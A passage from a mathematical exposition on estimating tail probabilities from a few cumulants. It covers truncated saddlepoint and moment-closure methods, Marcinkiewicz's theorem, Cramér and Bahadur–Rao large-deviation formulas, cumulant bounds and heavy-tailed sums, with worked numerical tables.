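The second option adds information that the tracked cumulants don't contain, and the last no longer matches those cumulants exactly. Some population models need neither option. *Numerical approximations of population size distributions for multi-type branching processes* (2026) applies the saddlepoint method to the full generating function, so it needs no truncation.

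### Fitting a family with a known CGF

An alternative to truncating the CGF is to choose a family of distributions with a known CGF and adjust its parameters to match the tracked cumulants. A shifted gamma distribution can match any mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and positive skewness $\lambda_3$. Its shape parameter is $4/\lambda_3^2$, its scale is $\sigma\lambda_3/2$, and it starts at $\mu-2\sigma/\lambda_3$. Because it is a valid probability distribution, its CGF is convex and its tail probabilities can't be negative.

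For S, the recipe gives shape 10, scale 1 and starting point 0. The fit is exact only because S belongs to the chosen family.

A shifted inverse Gaussian distribution can match the same three cumulants. Its mean before shifting is 15, its variance is 10 and the shift is −5. Its probability of exceeding 20 is 5.15 × 10⁻³, only 3% above the value for S, but the probability is 42% higher at 30 and 2.7 times as high at 40. The gap keeps growing because the inverse Gaussian tail falls roughly like $e^{-0.75x}$ and the gamma tail like $e^{-x}$. The mean, variance and skewness can't show which rate is right, since both distributions share them. The fourth cumulant differs, giving an excess kurtosis of 0.667 for the inverse Gaussian and 0.6 for the gamma, but knowing it would only rule out one of these two families, not identify the right one.

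Fitting the family can also constrain the tail much more than fixing its rate of decay would. If the skewness is negative, the fitted gamma distribution is reversed and has an upper limit $2/|\lambda_3|$ standard deviations above the mean. With a skewness of −0.5, the estimated probability of exceeding any threshold more than four standard deviations above the mean is exactly zero. If the skewness is zero, the fit is a normal distribution, however large the kurtosis is.

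Kolassa, in *Saddlepoint Approximations in the Case of Intractable Cumulant Generating Functions*, shows that the choice of substitute matters even when the true K is available. The logistic distribution's saddlepoint equation is hard to solve, so Kolassa finds the saddlepoint from the CGF of the double exponential distribution, $-\log(1-t^2)$, and then evaluates the true K there. Both functions become infinite at t = ±1, and the difference between them stays bounded. The results are about as good as those from the exact saddlepoint, even though the two distributions have different variances. Multiplying the substitute by a constant to match the variance, which is the second cumulant, makes the approximation work poorly in this example. The two functions then grow at different rates near ±1, and accuracy in the tail depends on how K behaves there.

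## What goes wrong when the untracked cumulants are set to zero

The truncated saddlepoint method sets every untracked cumulant to zero, as do many methods for computing cumulants. Only the normal distribution has finitely many nonzero cumulants, so no distribution has the full list of cumulants that such a method assumes. The averages it computes can still be accurate, but it can also produce negative variances, energies and molecule counts.

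### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

Józef Marcinkiewicz showed in 1939 that if the logarithm of the characteristic function $E[e^{itX}]$ is a polynomial in $t$, then its degree is at most two and $X$ is either normal or constant. The logarithm is such a polynomial when all the cumulants beyond some order are zero. Therefore, any distribution that has cumulants of every order and is neither normal nor constant has infinitely many nonzero cumulants.

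The proof compares the moment generating function at complex and real arguments. The number $e^{(u+iv)X}$ has size $e^{uX}$, because $e^{ivX}$ always has size 1. The size of an average can't exceed the average size, so

$$|M(u+iv)|\le M(u).$$

*Generalization of a theorem of Marcinkiewicz* relies on this inequality, as earlier proofs did. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that if the logarithm is a polynomial near zero, M is finite everywhere, so we may use the inequality at any complex number.

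Now suppose K is a polynomial of degree m ≥ 3 whose highest term is $ct^m$. Since $M=e^K$, the inequality requires the real part of K(u + iv) to be at most K(u). Far from zero only the highest term matters. At the point $t=re^{i\theta}$, whose real part is r cos θ, dividing by $r^m$ and letting r grow gives

$$c\cos(m\theta)\le c\cos^m\theta\quad\text{for every angle }\theta.$$

If c is positive, setting θ = 2π/m makes the left side c and the right side smaller, because cos(2π/m) is strictly between −1 and 1. If c is negative, setting θ = π/m makes the left side positive and the right side negative. Either way the inequality fails, so K can't have degree 3 or more. For m = 2 and positive c, the condition is cos 2θ ≤ cos² θ, which always holds, so it doesn't rule out the normal distribution.

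The truncated CGF of S, the ten-exponential example, badly violates the inequality. At t = 2i, the real part of $K_4$ is −20 + 40 = 20, which would give the average of $e^{2iS}$ a size of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Since $e^{2iS}$ always has size 1, its average can have size at most 1, and the Actual size of that average is 1/3125.

The failure is different when the fourth cumulant is negative. *Staying positive* (Amoretti and Brattan, 2026) considers a noise variable with variance 1, fourth cumulant −1.2 and all other cumulants zero. These cumulants can be converted into a density, but it is negative between about 3.0 and 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Adjusting the two nonzero cumulants can't fix this, whereas a Gram–Charlier density is positive if its skewness and kurtosis are in the safe region.

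The tracked cumulants can still be correct under the theorem. A kick of ±0.88 with equal probability, plus independent normal noise of variance 0.225, has the same variance and fourth cumulant as Amoretti and Brattan's example, and it is a genuine distribution whose later cumulants are not all zero. The theorem also doesn't limit how accurate a truncation can be for averages. Hänggi and Talkner (1980), in *A remark on truncation schemes of cumulant hierarchies*, conclude that truncating beyond the second order can be useful, but that nobody can justify it in advance. One has to check numerically whether the results stabilize as the order increases.

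### Cutting an endless chain of equations

Truncation is most common in the study of systems that change randomly over time. From the rules of such a system one can derive an equation for the rate of change of each moment. If the rules are linear, the equation for a moment contains only moments of the same or lower order, and one can solve the equations exactly. Nonlinear rules bring in higher moments. The equation for the mean then contains the second moment, the equation for the second moment contains the third, and the chain never ends. (Cumulants passing through the nonlinear layers of a neural network raise the same problem.)

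*Cumulant-neglect closure*, which Matis and Kiffe used for animal populations, cuts the chain at a chosen order. A second-order closure, for example, replaces the third moment with the value it would have if the third cumulant were zero, which leaves two equations in two unknowns.

A very small example is a jar of n molecules that destroy one another in pairs, at a total rate of n(n − 1). It is the pairing step of a gene-expression model from Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014), in *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics*, with the production of new molecules switched off. Each event lowers n by 2 and changes n² by −4n + 4, so

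$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{dt}E[n]&=-2E[n^2]+2E[n]\\
\frac{d}{dt}E[n^2]&=-4E[n^3]+8E[n^2]-4E[n].
\end{aligned}$$

Write μ for the mean and σ² for the variance. Setting the third cumulant to zero means replacing $E[n^3]$ by $\mu^3+3\mu\sigma^2$, and the two equations become

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\mu}{dt}&=2\mu-2\mu^2-2\sigma^2\\
\frac{d\sigma^2}{dt}&=4\mu(\mu-1)+8(1-\mu)\sigma^2.
\end{aligned}$$

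Start with exactly three molecules. The first event leaves one molecule, which has no partner, so nothing more can happen. The exact mean is $1+2e^{-6t}$ and the exact variance is $4e^{-6t}(1-e^{-6t})$. Solving the closed equations numerically gives something else:

| Time | Exact mean | Mean from closure | Exact variance | Variance from closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
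| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.4 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The jar always holds three molecules or one, so a mean of 0.93 is already impossible. By time 1 the closed equations predict a negative number of molecules, and the mean then diverges to minus infinity. The closure is accurate at first because the third cumulant really is zero at the start. But it soon overestimates the variance, and the variance term in the first equation keeps lowering the mean.

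### Negative energies and false oscillations

In turbulence, the equations for the correlations between velocities form the same kind of endless chain. A popular remedy was to set the fourth cumulants to zero. Robert Kraichnan and Yoshimitsu Ogura both questioned it in 1961. In *A consequence of the zero-fourth-cumulant approximation in the decay of isotropic turbulence* (1963), Ogura then solved the closed equations numerically to get the energy spectrum, which gives the kinetic energy at each length scale and so can't be negative.

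Ogura tried four starting values of the Reynolds number, which measures how strong the fluid's inertia is relative to its viscosity. The spectrum became negative at time 2.8 for a Reynolds number of 28.8 and at time 4.2 for 14.4, in units set by the energy-containing motions. Ogura found no negative values at 7.2 and 1.8, where viscosity largely controls the flow and the nonlinear term that creates the chain has little effect.

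Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima tested whether closures on chemical reaction networks met minimal conditions. The mean and variance had to stay positive, and the solution had to settle to the same steady state from every starting point, as the exact moments do. In the gene-expression model, where a cell makes proteins in bursts of 20 on average, the second-order closure met these conditions only when the steady state had more than about 25 proteins per cell. Real cells often contain just a few copies of a protein. At a low production rate, the third-order closure settled to a steady state with a negative variance.

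Going to higher order made the estimated mean more accurate wherever the closure worked, but it also raised the minimum number of proteins from 26 at second order to 31 at third, 61 at fourth and 75 at fifth.

For other networks, the closed equations gave believable numbers but the wrong long-run behaviour. The Schlögl model is a reaction that has two stable concentrations if one ignores randomness, but a single long-run distribution if one includes it. The closed equations gave two different long-run means, depending on the starting point, once the volume reached 147 with the second-order closure or 707 with the fifth-order one. These means do not simply correspond to the distribution's two peaks, since the exact distribution already has two peaks at a volume of 30. Schnoerr and colleagues found that the two means give some information about the position and width of the peaks but none about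 their heights, which are needed to know how likely each state is.

In the Brusselator, a standard model of an oscillating reaction, individual runs oscillate but drift out of step, so the average over runs settles to a steady value. But the closed equations predicted averages that oscillate forever once the volume exceeded a threshold, which was 22 at second order and 4,900 at fifth. For 8 of 12 further choices of the reaction rates, the second-order closure gave no sensible long-run answer at any volume.

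*Comparison of different moment-closure approximations for stochastic chemical kinetics* (Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima, 2015) compares setting the untracked cumulants to zero with three other closures, which assume Poisson cumulants, assume log-normal moments, or set the higher central moments to zero. Setting the cumulants to zero gave physically meaningful results over a considerably larger range of conditions than the other three. Where all four worked, they were about equally accurate.

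Setting the untracked cumulants to zero works especially poorly for distributions with two peaks. Hänggi and Talkner predicted that low-order truncation would converge poorly for a system that is equally likely to be in either of two states. In *Unit-Circle Moment Closure*, Su and Wang (2026) simulated a particle that moves between two wells under random kicks. The particle starts in the left well, and the exact distribution slowly develops a second peak on the right. By time 1, the density reconstructed from ten cumulants had false ripples and was negative in one stretch. Closures with more cumulants became unstable and eventually diverged.

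### Where neglecting cumulants works

The theorem does allow a second-order closure. Any mean and positive variance belong to some normal distribution, so the closure describes a real distribution as long as the variance stays positive. It can be very accurate if the system is close to normal. But a normal distribution may be the wrong kind, since it includes negative values, which are impossible for a number of molecules.

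*Ott-Antonsen ansatz is the only admissible truncation of a circular cumulant series* (Goldobin and Dolmatova, 2019) gives the equations of fluid mechanics as an example. Mass, momentum and energy correspond to the first few moments of the molecules' velocities, and neglecting the third cumulant closes the equations for compressible flow. This is very accurate for nearly all large-scale processes on the Earth's surface, because frequent collisions keep the velocities close to normally distributed. But colliding grains or asteroids, which lose energy at each impact, have velocities that are far from normally distributed, and describing them requires higher cumulants.

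Similarly, according to Craske (2019) in *Adjoint chaos via cumulant truncation*, one can sometimes neglect third-order cumulants in turbulent flows if the eddies interact mainly with a steady shear and only weakly with each other. Second-order closures have done well for planetary jets and for flow along walls, but the Lorenz equations, a small chaotic model of convection, need higher cumulants.

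Truncating beyond the second order can also work. In *Dimension reduction of noisy interacting systems*, Zagli, Pavliotis and colleagues (2023) modelled an infinite population of particles that attract one another, each in a double-well potential. They cite the theorem and call cumulant truncation inconsistent, but still use it. With four cumulants, they closely reproduced the exact relation between the noise level and the particles' mean position. The absolute error was at most about 0.1, and using more cumulants reduced it.

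Adding cumulants improved Zagli and colleagues' results and worsened Su and Wang's, though both used the same double-well potential. The likely reason is the attraction between particles in Zagli and colleagues' test. It is strong enough that each particle effectively moves in one well instead of two, so the exact distribution has a single peak. Su and Wang modeled only one particle, and its distribution ends up with two peaks.

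All these successes concern averages or the bulk of a distribution, and an accurate mean is weak evidence for an accurate tail.

### Inequalities that real cumulants satisfy

Some lists of cumulants are impossible already at the fourth order. For a standardised variable Z, the average of a square can't be negative, so

$$0\le E\big[(Z^2-\lambda_3Z-1)^2\big]=\lambda_4+2-\lambda_3^2,$$

which gives

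$$\lambda_4\ge\lambda_3^2-2.$$

Equality holds only if $Z^2-\lambda_3Z-1$ is always zero, so Z can then take only two values. If the inequality is strict, some distribution has the given mean, variance, skewness and excess kurtosis. Four cumulants that satisfy the inequality are called *realisable*. For S the condition is 0.6 ≥ −1.6, which holds easily.

The inequality implies that a third-order closure, which sets λ4 to zero, can be consistent with a distribution only if the skewness is at most √2 in absolute value. An exponential variable has skewness 2, so its excess kurtosis must be at least 2 (it is 6). No distribution has the same first three cumulants as an exponential variable and a fourth cumulant of zero.

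Amoretti and Brattan extend the bounds to the sixth order for symmetric distributions, whose odd cumulants vanish apart from the mean. In standard units,

$$\lambda_6\ge\lambda_4^2-9\lambda_4-6.$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $E[Z^4]^2\le E[Z^2]\,E[Z^6]$ when we write the moments in terms of cumulants. With an excess kurtosis λ4 of −1.2, as in the noise example, the sixth cumulant must be at least 6.24, but the truncation sets it to zero. In general, a sixth cumulant of zero is possible only if λ4 is between about −0.62 and 9.62.

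Stricter bounds hold when one can split X into any number of independent, identically distributed pieces. Each of n pieces has n times the excess kurtosis of X and n times its squared skewness. Applying the first inequality to one piece gives λ4 ≥ λ3² − 2/n, and since n can be as large as we like,

$$\lambda_4\ge\lambda_3^2.$$

Such a variable can't have negative excess kurtosis. Amoretti and Brattan apply this reasoning to a published model of a Brownian particle in which the noise has a negative fourth cumulant. Both the variance and the fourth cumulant are proportional to the time step, so the squared variance shrinks faster than the fourth cumulant as the step gets shorter, and the cumulants eventually violate the bound. Below a minimum step, no probability distribution has the cumulants that the model prescribes.

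Checks like these can detect an impossible set of tracked cumulants, but passing them doesn't show that a tail estimate is accurate. The cumulants of S pass, yet the normal approximation to its tail is wrong by a factor of trillions.

### Truncating something else

Marcinkiewicz's theorem is about ordinary cumulants. Expansions of other generating functions have different rules, and some of them can stop early.

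For a count N, such as the number of galaxies in a region, the *factorial cumulants* are the coefficients, in the same form as before, of the expansion of $\log E[(1+h)^N]$ in powers of h. A Poisson count with mean m has $\log E[(1+h)^N]=mh$, so all its factorial cumulants after the first are zero, whereas its ordinary cumulants all equal m. Keeping only the first two factorial cumulants gives a genuine random pattern of points, the Gauss–Poisson process, in which points occur singly or in pairs and the singles and pairs are scattered independently (Kerscher 2001, *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions*).

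In this picture, pairs can only add to the variance of a Poisson count, so the model allows clustering but not repulsion. Even if every point belongs to a pair, the variance is at most twice the mean. Kerscher found that galaxies strongly violate the conditions because they form groups much larger than two. Modeling them requires keeping more factorial cumulants, each with its own constraints.

Setting cumulants to zero causes worse problems for angles than for ordinary variables. Goldobin and Dolmatova study the phases of oscillators, such as the positions of neurons in their firing cycles. They build *circular cumulants* from the averages $E[e^{im\varphi}]$, where φ is the phase, just as ordinary cumulants are built from moments. Keeping only the first circular cumulant gives a valid distribution, the wrapped Cauchy. Keeping any larger finite number makes some of the averages exceed 1 in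 magnitude, which is impossible because $e^{im\varphi}$ always has magnitude 1.

Goldobin and Dolmatova recommend keeping only a few circular cumulants when they shrink geometrically with order, so that the neglected ones are small. They found this pattern in data from biological and electrochemical oscillators. But truncation fails for some quantities even when the neglected cumulants are small. In one widely used neuron model, the firing rate computed from any finite number of circular cumulants diverges.

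A third kind of cumulant, the *Boolean cumulant*, suits noise that stays at a random level for a random time and then jumps to a new one. *Boolean Cumulants and Exact Reduced Descriptions of Renewal-Driven Systems* (Bianucci and Mannella, 2026) shows that if the waiting times are exponential, the Boolean cumulants of the levels determine how the noise affects a system. For levels ξ that are symmetric about zero, the second Boolean cumulant is $b_2=E[\xi^2]$ and the fourth is $b_4=E[\xi^4]-E[\xi^2]^2$. Setting all Boolean cumulants after the second to zero is exact only when the noise switches between two opposite, equally likely levels. Otherwise the leading error is proportional to $b_4/b_2$. Bianucci and Mannella warn that this ratio controls the error in relaxation rates and low-order moments, and that the long-run density can be inaccurate even when those match closely. The edges and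 tails of that density depend on which levels the noise can take.

Su and Wang's unit-circle closure sets nothing to zero. It estimates the missing moments in four steps:

1. Choose an interval that contains nearly all of the distribution and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.
2. Replace the known moments by averages of Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on that interval. Ordinary moments can grow very quickly with their order, but these averages can't.
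3. Fit the last few averages with a sum of powers $z^n$, keeping only values of z inside the unit circle, and use the fit to predict later averages.
4. Convert the predictions back into ordinary moments.

In the double-well test, this closure remained stable and tracked the movement of probability between the wells and the final two peaks. It used 30 moments, while the closure that failed used ten cumulants, but adding more cumulants would not have fixed that closure. With 20 and with 40 moments, the method also reproduced a fixed three-peaked density better than two standard alternatives did. These are far more moments than people usually have when they estimate a tail from a few cumulants, and the smallest of the three peaks held 20% of the probability, so none of them was a rare event.

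## How far into the tail each approximation holds

The comparisons so far kept the number of terms n at ten and moved the threshold. Theorems about accuracy usually let n grow too, and the result depends on how fast the threshold moves away from the mean as n grows. Let z be the threshold's distance from the mean, in standard deviations of the sum. In the *central* regime, z stays fixed and the relative error of even the normal approximation goes to zero. For *moderate deviations*, z grows, but more slowly than √n. For *large deviations*, z is proportional to √n, so the average of the terms exceeds its mean by a fixed amount.

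The ratio z/√n shows which regime a single sum resembles, though it doesn't belong to any of them. For S, the ten-exponential example, this ratio is 1, 2 and 3 at the thresholds 20, 30 and 40. These are large deviations, since the average of the ten terms is two, three and four times its mean.

### Cramér's theorem

Harald Cramér worked on insurance risk and wanted to know how wrong the normal approximation could be for a large total of claims. His 1938 article, which Hugo Touchette translated in 2018 as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, first shows that the existing absolute-error bound guarantees a vanishing relative error only while z stays below $\tfrac12\sqrt{\log n}$. For a sum of a million terms, that limit is less than 1.9 standard deviations.

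Cramér's theorem reaches much further. It requires $E[e^{tX}]$ to be finite for all t in some interval around zero, where X is a single term. Write $\ell_r$ for the standardised cumulants of X. If z is greater than 1 and grows more slowly than √n, then

$$P(Z>z)=Q(z)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{z^3}{\sqrt n}\,C\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n}\right)\right]\left(1+O\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n}\right)\right),$$

$$C(y)=\frac{\ell_3}{6}+\frac{\ell_4-3\ell_3^2}{24}\,y+\frac{\ell_5-10\ell_3\ell_4+15\ell_3^3}{120}\,y^2+\cdots$$

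Here O(z/√n) denotes an error of at most a constant times z/√n. Cramér's original version had an extra factor of log n in the error unless the distribution of X was partly continuous, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Cramér theorem*. The proof uses exponential tilting, as the saddlepoint method does.

In terms of the sum's own skewness and kurtosis, the exponent is

$$\frac{\lambda_3z^3}{6}+\frac{(\lambda_4-3\lambda_3^2)z^4}{24}+\cdots$$

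The first term is the quantity whose exponential the Edgeworth expansion replaces with a few Taylor terms. Cramér's formula leaves it in the exponent.

### A rule for m tracked cumulants

The cumulant of order r first appears in the exponent in a term proportional to

$$n\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n}\right)^r=\frac{z^r}{n^{r/2-1}}.$$

With cumulants tracked up to order m, the first missing term has r = m + 1. Leaving out a term from the exponent multiplies the estimate by a wrong factor, which approaches 1 only if the term approaches zero. Unless its coefficient happens to be zero, the relative error therefore vanishes only if z grows more slowly than

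$$n^{(m-1)/(2(m+1))}.$$

The normal approximation holds for deviations from the mean that are small compared with $n^{1/6}$ standard deviations. Including skewness extends this limit to $n^{1/4}$, and adding kurtosis extends it to $n^{3/10}$. The power of $n$ approaches 1/2 only as $m$, the number of cumulants used, grows without limit. The same rule applies to Cramér's formula and to the truncated saddlepoint method, whose exponent has an error of the same order.

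For a skewed distribution, adding cumulants to an Edgeworth or Gram–Charlier expansion reduces the error within the normal approximation's range but does not extend that range. If z grows like $n^{1/6}$, then $\lambda_3z^3/6$ approaches a nonzero constant, and a fixed number of Taylor terms never reproduces its exponential exactly.

For a sum of n exponentials, the first missing term is $n(z/\sqrt n)^{m+1}/(m+1)$ in size. This table shows the z at which it reaches 0.1, enough to change the estimate by about 10%:

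| Cumulants in the exponent | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Plus skewness | 1.4 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Plus kurtosis | 1.7 | 6.9 | 55 |

For a sum of a million terms, correcting for skewness alone is accurate out to 25 standard deviations, which is enough for any practical purpose because the probability there is below $10^{-130}$. The approximation fails before two standard deviations when the sum has only ten terms, even if it also corrects for kurtosis.

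The same powers appear in related problems. Linnik (1961), in *Limit Theorems for Sums of Independent Variables Taking into Account Large Deviations*, asked how far the normal approximation holds without any correction. Beyond $n^{1/6}$, Linnik's conditions involve the moments of X and the sequence 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. This fits the rule, because zero skewness removes the term that limits the normal approximation to $n^{1/6}$. *Mod-phi convergence I* (2013) describes the correction needed at the edge of the zone where the normal approximation works, for a wide class of variables that need not be sums. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (October 2026) studies dependent variables.

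When the approximation has to be estimated from data, Robinson and Skovgaard (1998) show in *Bounds for probabilities of small relative errors* that saddlepoint and bootstrap estimates can still have a small relative error for z of order $n^{1/6}$. The chance of drawing a sample for which this fails is about as small as the tail probability itself.

### Cramér's series for the ten exponentials

For exponential terms, the series adds up to a simple function. With c = z/√n, the exponent is

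$$n\left(\frac{c^3}{3}-\frac{c^4}{4}+\frac{c^5}{5}-\cdots\right)=n\left(\frac{c^2}{2}-c+\log(1+c)\right).$$

Döring and colleagues derive the same series for gamma variables in general. It diverges for c > 1, which for S means above 20, because the logarithm is infinite at c = −1, where S = 0. A power series around the mean can't converge further above the mean than the distance to such a point below it, and S = 0 is 10 below the mean.

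This table shows the exponent as cumulants are added:

| Highest cumulant used | S above 15 | S above 20 | S above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.8 | −13.3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 50.7 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.2 | −56.0 |
| All (from the formula) | 0.30 | 1.9 | 11.0 |

The series converges quickly at 15 and very slowly at 20. At 30, each additional cumulant makes the exponent less accurate. But the function that the series expands still gives a good estimate at 30, where multiplying the normal tail by $e^{11.0}$ gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, within about 5% of the true probability.

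The truncated saddlepoint method did much better at 30 with the same cumulants, because its power series in the tilt t converges at the saddlepoint for every threshold above the mean. Cramér's series expands the result in powers of the threshold, so it diverges much sooner. With a few cumulants and a distant threshold, solving the saddlepoint equation numerically is therefore better than using the expanded formula.

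### Large deviations and the Bahadur–Rao formula

When z is proportional to √n, every term of Cramér's exponent is proportional to n. Leaving one out then multiplies the estimate by a wrong factor that grows or shrinks exponentially as n increases. Large-deviation theory avoids the series and uses the *rate function*

$$I(a)=\max_t\,\bigl(ta-K(t)\bigr),$$

where K is the CGF of a single term and a is a fixed value above its mean. The maximum is at the saddlepoint, K′(t) = a. The probability that the average exceeds a falls roughly like $e^{-nI(a)}$, in the sense that its logarithm divided by −n approaches I(a). The Chernoff bound for the average is exactly $e^{-nI(a)}$.

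The average of $n$ independent exponential variables with mean 1 has the rate function $I(a)=a-1-\log a$, so $I(2)=0.307$, while the normal approximation gives a rate of 0.5. The resulting error grows with $n$. For the probability that the average exceeds 2, the difference in rates alone makes the normal approximation too small by a factor of 7 when $n=10$ and 240 million when $n=100$.

The rate alone leaves out a factor that varies more slowly with n. Cramér found its form for distributions that are partly continuous, and Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, gave the refinement that now has their names:

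$$P(\text{average}>a)\approx\frac{e^{-nI(a)}}{t\sqrt{2\pi nK''(t)}}.$$

For variables with a density, the relative error shrinks like 1/n. (Lattice variables need a different factor.) Fu, Li and Zhao (1993), in *On large deviation expansion of distribution of maximum likelihood estimator*, write out the next correction explicitly. For exponentials, with c = a − 1, it multiplies the formula by

$$1-\frac1n\left(\frac1{c^2}+\frac1c+\frac1{12}\right).$$

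For S, the two versions give:

| Threshold | Exact probability | Bahadur–Rao | With the next correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0699 | 0.0980 | 0.0384 |
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 5.87 × 10⁻³ | 4.64 × 10⁻³ |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.13 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.91 × 10⁻⁹ |

The formula gets more accurate further into the tail, unlike the expansions around the normal distribution. It fails near the mean, where t approaches zero and the estimate becomes infinite. The Lugannani–Rice formula uses the same K and also works near the mean. *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012) gives expansions that hold uniformly in the threshold, so a no longer has to be fixed.

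All of these formulas use K at the saddlepoint t. For moderate deviations, t is close to z/√n in standard units and goes to zero, so the first few derivatives of K at zero are enough. For large deviations, t stays a fixed distance from zero as n grows, and K there depends on every cumulant.

Two variables can have the same first five cumulants but very different tail probabilities. For example, a variable that equals 0.416, 2.294 or 6.290 with probabilities 71.1%, 27.9% and 1.04% matches the first five cumulants of an exponential variable with mean 1, apart from rounding. The probability that the average of n independent exponentials exceeds 7 falls roughly like $e^{-4.05n}$. For the three-valued variable, that probability is zero for every n, because no draw exceeds 6.290.

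### Bounding all the higher cumulants

A guarantee therefore needs some information about the untracked cumulants, but it doesn't need their values. The *method of cumulants*, which Rudzkis, Saulis and Statulevičius developed in Lithuania, needs only an upper bound on their size. In the form that Döring and colleagues present, a standardised variable X must satisfy

$$|\kappa_r|\le\frac{(r!)^{1+\gamma}}{\Delta^{r-2}}\qquad\text{for every }r\ge3,$$

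for some γ ≥ 0 and Δ > 0. A large Δ means that X is close to normal. For sums of n similar independent terms, Δ grows like √n. If γ = 0, the CGF is finite near zero. If γ is positive, $E[e^{tX}]$ may be infinite for every positive t, and the theorem still applies.

The theorem covers thresholds from zero up to

$$\Delta_\gamma=\frac16\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{18}}\right)^{1/(1+2\gamma)}$$

standard deviations. In this range, the tail probability is the normal tail times $e^{L(z)}$, where L(z) is a version of Cramér's exponent and is at most $z^3/(1.54\,\Delta_\gamma)$ in size. The remaining relative error is at most a constant times $(z+1)/\Delta_\gamma$, as long as z stays below a fixed fraction of $\Delta_\gamma$.

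Because of its constants, this result is more useful for proving limit theorems than for calculating probabilities. For a sum of n exponentials, γ = 0 and Δ = √n, so the range for S ends at 0.12 standard deviations. The sum would need about 650 million terms to guarantee a relative error below 10% at 3.16 standard deviations, which is where the threshold 20 lies for S.

The same kind of bound also gives an upper limit on the tail probability at every threshold. If $|\kappa_r|\le\tfrac12r!\,H/\Delta^{r-2}$ for every r ≥ 2, then a result of Bentkus and Rudzkis gives

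$$P(X\ge z)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2(H+z/\Delta)}\right).$$

S satisfies the condition with H = 1 and Δ = √10. The limit is 0.082 at the threshold 20, 1.3 × 10⁻³ at 30 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 40. These limits are well above the true probabilities and also above the Chernoff bound computed with the true K. But the limit holds for every distribution that satisfies the condition, and no method based on four cumulants alone has come with such a guarantee.

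Proofs of such a bound usually rely on how X is built. For example, suppose X is the sum of the products $X_iX_{i+1}$ over a long row of independent variables. The products are dependent, so their cumulants don't simply add, and the r-th cumulant of X is a sum of *mixed* cumulants, one for every way of choosing r products in order. A mixed cumulant is zero whenever the chosen products split into two independent groups. Each product shares a variable with at most two others, so most of the mixed cumulants vanish, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the row, as it would if the products were independent. According to Döring and colleagues, researchers have used this approach to study how often a small pattern occurs in a random graph.

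Data can't establish the bound. Döring and colleagues show that it holds for some Δ exactly when $E[\exp(\delta|X|^{1/(1+\gamma)})]$ is finite for some positive δ, so assuming the bound means assuming something about how fast the tail falls.

The survey also includes a theorem that uses finitely many cumulants. If the cumulants up to order s + 2 satisfy a similar factorial bound, the approximation holds up to about √s/5 standard deviations, for even s up to 2Δ². With four cumulants, s = 2 and the range is 0.29 standard deviations. Even within that range, the theorem allows an error of more than 100 times the estimate. More cumulants don't help much with S, because its skewness limits s to 4.

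### When one large term causes the rare event

When ten exponentials add up to 30, typically many of them are larger than usual. When the terms have heavy tails, it is more likely that one is enormous and the others are ordinary. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, makes this precise for power-law tails with exponents between 0 and 2. Given that the sum exceeds a very high threshold x, with probability close to 1 exactly one term exceeds x and the rest together are small compared with x. *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* (2025) calls this the single large jump principle. It also applies to other power-law tails if the threshold is high enough.

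For terms with mean zero, the tail probability of the sum is then approximately nP(X > x). Vogel (2022) bounds the error of this approximation in *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables*. Comparing it with the normal approximation, as *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) does, shows where it replaces the normal one.

The sum of 1,000 independent variables, each with Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 0.006, so by these measures it is almost perfectly normal. Each variable's tail probability falls like $9.5/x^5$, so the fourth cumulant is the last that exists.

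| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal approximation | With kurtosis in the exponent | One large term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The crossover is at about 5.5 standard deviations. At 10 standard deviations, the kurtosis correction multiplies the normal tail by 12, but the required factor is about $10^{14}$. Adding higher-order terms can't make up the difference because the higher cumulants don't exist.

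The sum of 500 double exponential variables also has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 0.006. Its tails are light enough for Cramér's theorem, and its tail probability at 10 standard deviations is about 7 × 10⁻²³. The two sums have the same first four standardised cumulants, but their tail probabilities at this point differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

Summing more variables moves the crossover outwards very slowly. With a million t variables instead of 1,000, the crossover is at 7.3 standard deviations. For power-law tails with finite variance, it grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, whereas under Cramér's condition the normal approximation's range grows at least like $n^{1/6}$.

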